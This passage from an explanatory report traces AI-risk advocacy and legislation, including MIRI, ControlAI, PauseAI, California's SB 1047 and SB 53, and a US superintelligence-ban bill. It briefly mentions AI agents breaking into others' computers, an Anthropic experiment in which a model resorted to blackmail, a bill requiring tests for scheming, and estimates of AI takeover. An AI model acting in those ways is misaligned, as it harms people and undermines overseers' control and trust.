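A separate governance team, started in 2024, studies how a halt could work. It proposes monitoring the specialised chips used to train AI, because training a leading model takes so many of them that it is hard to hide. Inspectors would track the chips, check that nobody was using them for a large training run, and test what existing models could do. The team published a sample treaty in late 2025, and in June 2026 it had six papers ready for a workshop at ICML, the machine learning conference.

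No treaty would work without China. In October 2026, MIRI updated a memo of statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures, which it reads as showing a consistent willingness to discuss AI governance since at least 2017. But a government may be willing to discuss rules and still refuse to stop its own companies. In late 2025, MIRI admitted that the team was only beginning to work out which laws politicians could pass first.

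The team has had some access to officials. It took part in the working groups that helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and one of its researchers, Aaron Scher, spoke to the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers about checking compliance. Bourgon testified before a committee of Canada's House of Commons in late 2025. None of this has yet led to a rule that anyone can trace to MIRI.

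### Effects on legislators

In December 2025 MIRI (2025) said it was spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington. It also said that several members of Congress had told it the book influenced their thinking, but it did not name them, so readers cannot compare what those members did before and after reading it.

In a more visible case, Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers briefed Senator Bernie Sanders early in 2026, and he released a video of the meeting. In April he held a forum on the "existential threat" of AI and called for international cooperation. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligence, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported. The bill would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and would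 set prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations.

The bill is much closer to MIRI's demand than anything in Congress in 2023. But Sanders had heard the same warning from many other people. A week before he introduced the bill, he held a private briefing for senators, with Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra as the planned speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. His office presented the bill as a response to recent events and to the AI companies' own words. The Future of Life Institute had also called for a ban on superintelligence the previous October. MIRI may have helped to persuade Sanders early, but we can't tell from the bill how much MIRI contributed. The Republican majority in Congress is unlikely to pass it.

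The clearest link is to Brad Sherman, a Democratic representative from California, who held up a copy of the book at a hearing in January 2026 and announced a bill the following month. His office's page on the bill, the *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, cites the book's title as a summary of the danger and says that Sherman developed the bill "in consultation with" Soares.

Sherman did not adopt MIRI's main demand, however. He complains that companies and governments spend almost nothing on research into catastrophic risks, and his bill is meant to change that. MIRI welcomed the bill as a good sign but said the world still needed international coordination. Sherman's office notes that the proposed six-month pause never happened, "nor is any future pause likely".

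## Campaigning and lobbying since 2023

MIRI mostly tries to convince politicians that its argument is right. Other groups focus on getting politicians to make public commitments, or on making inaction hurt them politically. These groups publish little research and don't seek academic posts. They produce marches, draft laws and lists of supporters, which are easier to count than changes of mind, but a long list of supporters may have no effect on the law.

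### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Since late 2024 its staff have approached legislators one at a time, mostly without an introduction. They explain why AI might cause human extinction, then ask the legislator to sign a short statement. ControlAI publishes the names, so each signature makes signing a little less risky for the next legislator. It later asks supportive legislators to do something harder, such as give a speech or propose an amendment.

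ControlAI's British *Campaign Statement* opens by saying that AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, the wording of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. It asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise before winning the 2024 election, so Labour MPs could sign without opposing their own party. ControlAI's Canadian *Campaign Statement* goes further by asking for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence.

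By March 2026, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers, according to Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026). By August, it counted more than 400 in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and its website, *Superintelligent AI*, listed over 125 British and 30 Canadian supporters.

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, co-written by a forum user called lgonza, compares the British campaign with eight others. The writers disclose that they belong to a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They report that about 48 per cent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. The table gives some of their figures and monthly averages calculated from them.

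| Campaign | Aim | Supporters | Time | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding rules for powerful AI | 125 members of all UK legislatures | 16 months | 8 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 7 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 246 MPs and peers | 5½ years | 4 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 10 |

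In one comparison of campaigns, ControlAI's was among the fastest at recruiting supporters. But 32 of its 125 supporters sat in devolved legislatures and about half of the rest in the House of Lords, so it recruited only about three MPs a month, less than half the rate of the People's Pledge. ControlAI had only about three people working on Parliament, though, and its subject was much less familiar. The People's Pledge started with a sympathetic press and the support of 61 per cent of the public.

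ControlAI's supporters have taken action in Parliament as well as signing on to its campaign. Two debates in the House of Lords followed the campaign, and *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Kamal Ahmed, 2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who is now in the Lords, as leading the effort. In March 2026, eleven MPs from three parties backed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an emergency.

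On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence in Britain. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach.

ControlAI drafted that bill itself, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, so its influence on the text is unusually clear. But bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, and ControlAI has reached many backbenchers but hardly any ministers. lgonza and a colleague counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

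### PauseAI's protests and chapters

The Big Ask campaign ended in a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, after its organisers persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. PauseAI is trying to build that kind of public pressure. Joep Meindertsma started it in 2023 as a group on Discord, an online chat service. Its volunteers hand out leaflets, write to representatives, hold protests and train newcomers to start their own groups. They want a treaty that pauses the most advanced AI development worldwide.

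PauseAI says it has national groups in more than 15 countries and gets about 200 volunteer applications a month. It also says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years, which is under a tenth of what MIRI spent in 2025 alone. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders.

PauseAI's reasoning starts with politicians who already agree with it. At its conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, MEP Saskia Bricmont accepted its position but asked for more public support. She needs voters who will reward her for acting, or at least not punish her, and another briefing would not help with that.

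So far the crowds have been small. About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, which PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest to date. In October, protesters in the United States held a nationwide day of action, including a rally outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). On 21 November, PauseAI led another London march, from the BBC to Downing Street. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reported hundreds of marchers, while CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reported nearly 1,000, most of them young. The London crowd may have grown because PauseAI organised better, or because AI agents had been breaking into other people's computers over the summer.

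A mass movement is also harder to control than a briefing team. PauseAI organised the February march with groups that care mainly about present harms, and a later campaign opened with the threat to jobs. PauseAI's leaders worry that newcomers could turn the movement against technology in general, or towards violence. National groups must therefore accept a common charter, and PauseAI can withdraw their right to use its name.

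### California's SB 1047

Campaigners came much closer to a law in California, where Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill there, which usually means that they helped to write it and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth group that worked on a wider range of harms from AI; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on inequality and corporate power.

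The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who did not comply.

Supporters of the bill relied on scientists to show that concern about the danger extended beyond activists. Wiener's press releases quoted Hinton and Bengio. In August the two joined Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig in a letter that called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. The next month more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it.

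Some prominent AI researchers also opposed the bill, including Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose work helped start the boom in neural networks. Li argued that it would hurt university research and freely available models, because developers would be held responsible for what other people did with their work. Other opponents included OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

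Each side also accused the other's experts of having a stake in the result. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems. He gave up his shares during the dispute. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up. Legislators with no technical training could find famous professors on both sides, but had reason to distrust most of them.

Both houses passed the bill by large majorities, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked Li and two other academics to advise him on what to do instead. The endorsements may have helped the bill in the legislature, where Democrats held large majorities anyway, but they did not outweigh the opposition to it when Newsom made his decision.

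Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. That December, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, after weakening the version the legislature had passed. The table shows what the two laws kept.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, California, 2025 | RAISE Act, New York, 2025 |
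|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, sooner if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Compulsory outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Duty of reasonable care to prevent disasters | Yes | No | No |

These are among the clearest cases of policy influence by groups worried about AI risk, because the sponsors are listed in California's official record and much of the first bill's language survived in the second. But the laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do, and most leading companies already published safety plans voluntarily. The laws make it harder to drop those plans quietly, but would not by themselves stop a company from building something dangerous.

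### Bills in Congress

Campaigners have had less success in Washington. By August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's list of active AI bills, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), had a section on restrictions for developers. But the next month Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Congress had done little to rein in the industry and that President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight.

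The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced that September is the most ambitious. Its ban on superintelligence would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced systems would need the new federal department's approval before deployment. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

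Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal proposed a more modest bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which would make companies test their most advanced systems for scheming and loss of control before release. Both parties also defended state laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The ban would have prevented SB 53.

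### How AI became a partisan issue

Cooperation of this kind may not last. In 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and then studied four AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Sixty-five per cent of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties, but they disagreed about how. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. Support for building the government's own AI expertise was 31 percentage points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

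The four laws show how an issue can shift between bipartisan and partisan politics. Idaho's bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial at first required proof that the software was free of racial bias. After Republicans disputed that there was any bias, the sponsor, himself a Republican, dropped the requirement and asked only for transparency, and the legislature passed the bill unanimously. In 2019 Illinois legislators from both parties agreed that employers should tell applicants when AI reviewed their video interviews. Two years later a group of Republicans voted against making some employers report applicants' race. Colorado's law on racial discrimination by insurers' software passed on a party-line vote.

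Only about 2 per cent of the legislators Jacobson and colleagues contacted answered the survey, and all four bills in the study became law, so it can't show how often partisanship stops a bill from passing. None of the bills dealt with catastrophic risk either. Still, the study's finding that both parties accepted light rules more easily than strong ones is relevant to SB 53, which is a light rule.

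Their findings are bad news for the Sanders bill, which combines strong regulation with a new federal department. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, presented the bill as a cause backed by one wing of one party, and quoted Sanders urging candidates to start talking about it. Making AI an election issue may be the quickest way to get politicians' attention, but it gives the other party a reason to oppose whatever the first one proposes. Relying on one party is also risky. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the British campaigns that lgonza and a colleague studied, once had more than 130 MPs but had 49 after the 2024 election.

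ControlAI has so far avoided partisan division, since its British supporters come from several parties. In Congress, 18 Republicans and 21 Democrats had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047, a Democratic bill, so party loyalty did not defeat it either.

### Is political will the bottleneck?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials about AI risk. In the summer of 2026 he argued in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that people worried about AI should move much of their effort from research to work like his own. He acknowledges the conflict of interest.

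Segerie begins by claiming that people already know enough to reduce the risk a great deal. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices, gave its best score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic, but a company that copied the best practice of every rival would score 59 per cent. Segerie also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if the world carried on much as it was, and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement. Greenblatt has since raised the second figure to 19 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses, but even with the revised figure, an agreement would more than halve the risk he estimates.

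Companies will not adopt costly measures while they are racing one another, so governments have to compel them. Segerie thinks governments don't do so because most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, an estimate based mainly on his own meetings. He says the number of members of Congress who discuss the subject has risen from a handful in early 2023 to about 40, doubling every five and a half months. These figures are inconsistent, because a rise from five to 40 over three and a half years is three doublings, or one every 14 months.

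Segerie's best-known evidence for the silence comes from the 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI. His team searched them for exact words and found "cyber" in 518, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. A reader then had a language model check every submission for the idea rather than the words, and it found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that only about nine spoke of extinction or human disempowerment. The larger count is the better guide to whether diplomats heard about loss of control, but it was a minor theme by either count.

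Segerie blames his own field for part of this. American AI governance groups employ about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and organisations that fear extinction often leave it out of their public documents. He describes a joint submission in which about ten groups did not name a single risk because they feared officials would stop reading. He also thinks officials need to hear a message several times from different people, whereas funders see a second group with the same message as a waste. He would like at least as many advocates as researchers.

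The ratio alone does not establish that last step, because a field with few advocates can still gain more from its next researcher than from another advocate if research is what makes the advocates convincing. The best evidence for this comes from Segerie, who uses Anthropic's blackmail experiment in all his presentations to policymakers and calls it his best demonstration. But Summerfield and his colleagues thought such studies needed better controls, and an adviser whose main example turns out to be weak could lose an official's trust. Some readers also doubted that today's best practices would work on future systems. Segerie answered that companies would have to apply them before anyone could find out.

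Another reply is that politicians will act when something goes wrong, as they did on aviation and nuclear power, and that no number of meetings can replace an accident. Segerie concedes that Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments, may have raised political awareness more than all campaign groups combined. But the officials he met worried only about hacking. He argues that a crisis produces good laws only if officials already understand what it means and have a proposal ready.

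Advocacy can also do harm. The policy writer Dean Ball worries that governments will adopt bad rules early and then be unable to remove them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that raising alarm without a concrete proposal can make things worse, for instance by leading people to start new AI companies. Segerie thinks the disagreement with Ball depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If the chance is close to 50 per cent, delay is the greater danger, but someone who puts it at 1 per cent has good reason to wait for better rules.

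Segerie's account is also in tension with ControlAI's results. He cites a study that found long doorstep conversations changed attitudes only slightly, and concludes that a single meeting with an official achieves almost nothing. Yet ControlAI says nearly half of the unconvinced politicians it meets go on to sign. Perhaps politicians who agree to a meeting are already sympathetic, or signing is a much smaller step than changing one's mind. In either case, the number of signatures overstates how many politicians would give something up to reduce the risk.

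### What the public thinks

Polls show a similar gap between sharing concerns about AI and treating them as a priority. In June 2025 YouGov found that 43 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI causing human extinction. The share who expected AI to harm society had risen from 34 to 47 per cent in six months. But when Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only about 1 per cent mentioned AI. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* also points out that AI was missing from a Pew ranking of 24 national problems, which is weaker evidence because people could only rate the problems on Pew's list. All these polls predate the incidents of 2026.

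Poll results on particular laws depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2024, polls paid for by supporters of SB 1047 found large majorities for it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. Most people had probably never heard of the bill and were reacting to the pollster's description.

Elections are a harder test, since voters weigh AI against other issues. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026, and groups funded by the AI industry openly attacked him. According to a reader of Segerie's essay, he lost by about four points; the reader thought he had been expected to lose by ten or more. The difference might mean that the attacks backfired or that the early forecasts were poor.

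Public discussion can influence what politicians talk about even when few people vote on the issue. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress to test whether a rise in public messages came before a rise in politicians' messages. It did for AI in general and for messages about innovation and the economy, but not for messages about ethical and social risks.

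The public and Congress could have reacted to the same event, with the public reacting faster, so the order does not prove that the public influenced Congress. The data also end three years before ChatGPT's release, and Schiff did not track extinction as a separate subject. With those limits, the result supports PauseAI's decision to start with jobs. It also suggests a risk that politicians will respond to the part about jobs and ignore the rest.

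### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026. ControlAI, with little more than one full-time person working on it, had earlier taken about nine months to brief 18 members and the staff of about 90 offices. By mid-2026, 39 members had discussed human-level AI or loss of control, a total that took more than three years to reach.

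No campaign group planned the resignation. Segerie had suggested that summer that employees of AI companies might "even quit with a viral tweet", but he could not choose who would quit or when. Campaigners did not plan that summer's incidents either, and without them the same warning might have been in the news for only a day.

The episode counts against Segerie's view that a single event rarely makes politicians take the risks seriously. It may support his other claim, that preparation decides what happens next. Members of Congress who wanted to act could turn to tests, a pause or a ban, because campaigners and sympathetic colleagues had already worked out versions of each. But calling for action takes little effort, and members had plenty of other reasons to do it in an election year.

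ControlAI could find out how much its preparation mattered by comparing members of Congress whose offices it had briefed before September with similar members it had not reached, looking at what each group said and sponsored afterwards. Offices that accept a briefing are probably more interested to begin with, so the fairest comparison would be with offices that had agreed to a meeting but were still waiting for it when Coxon resigned.
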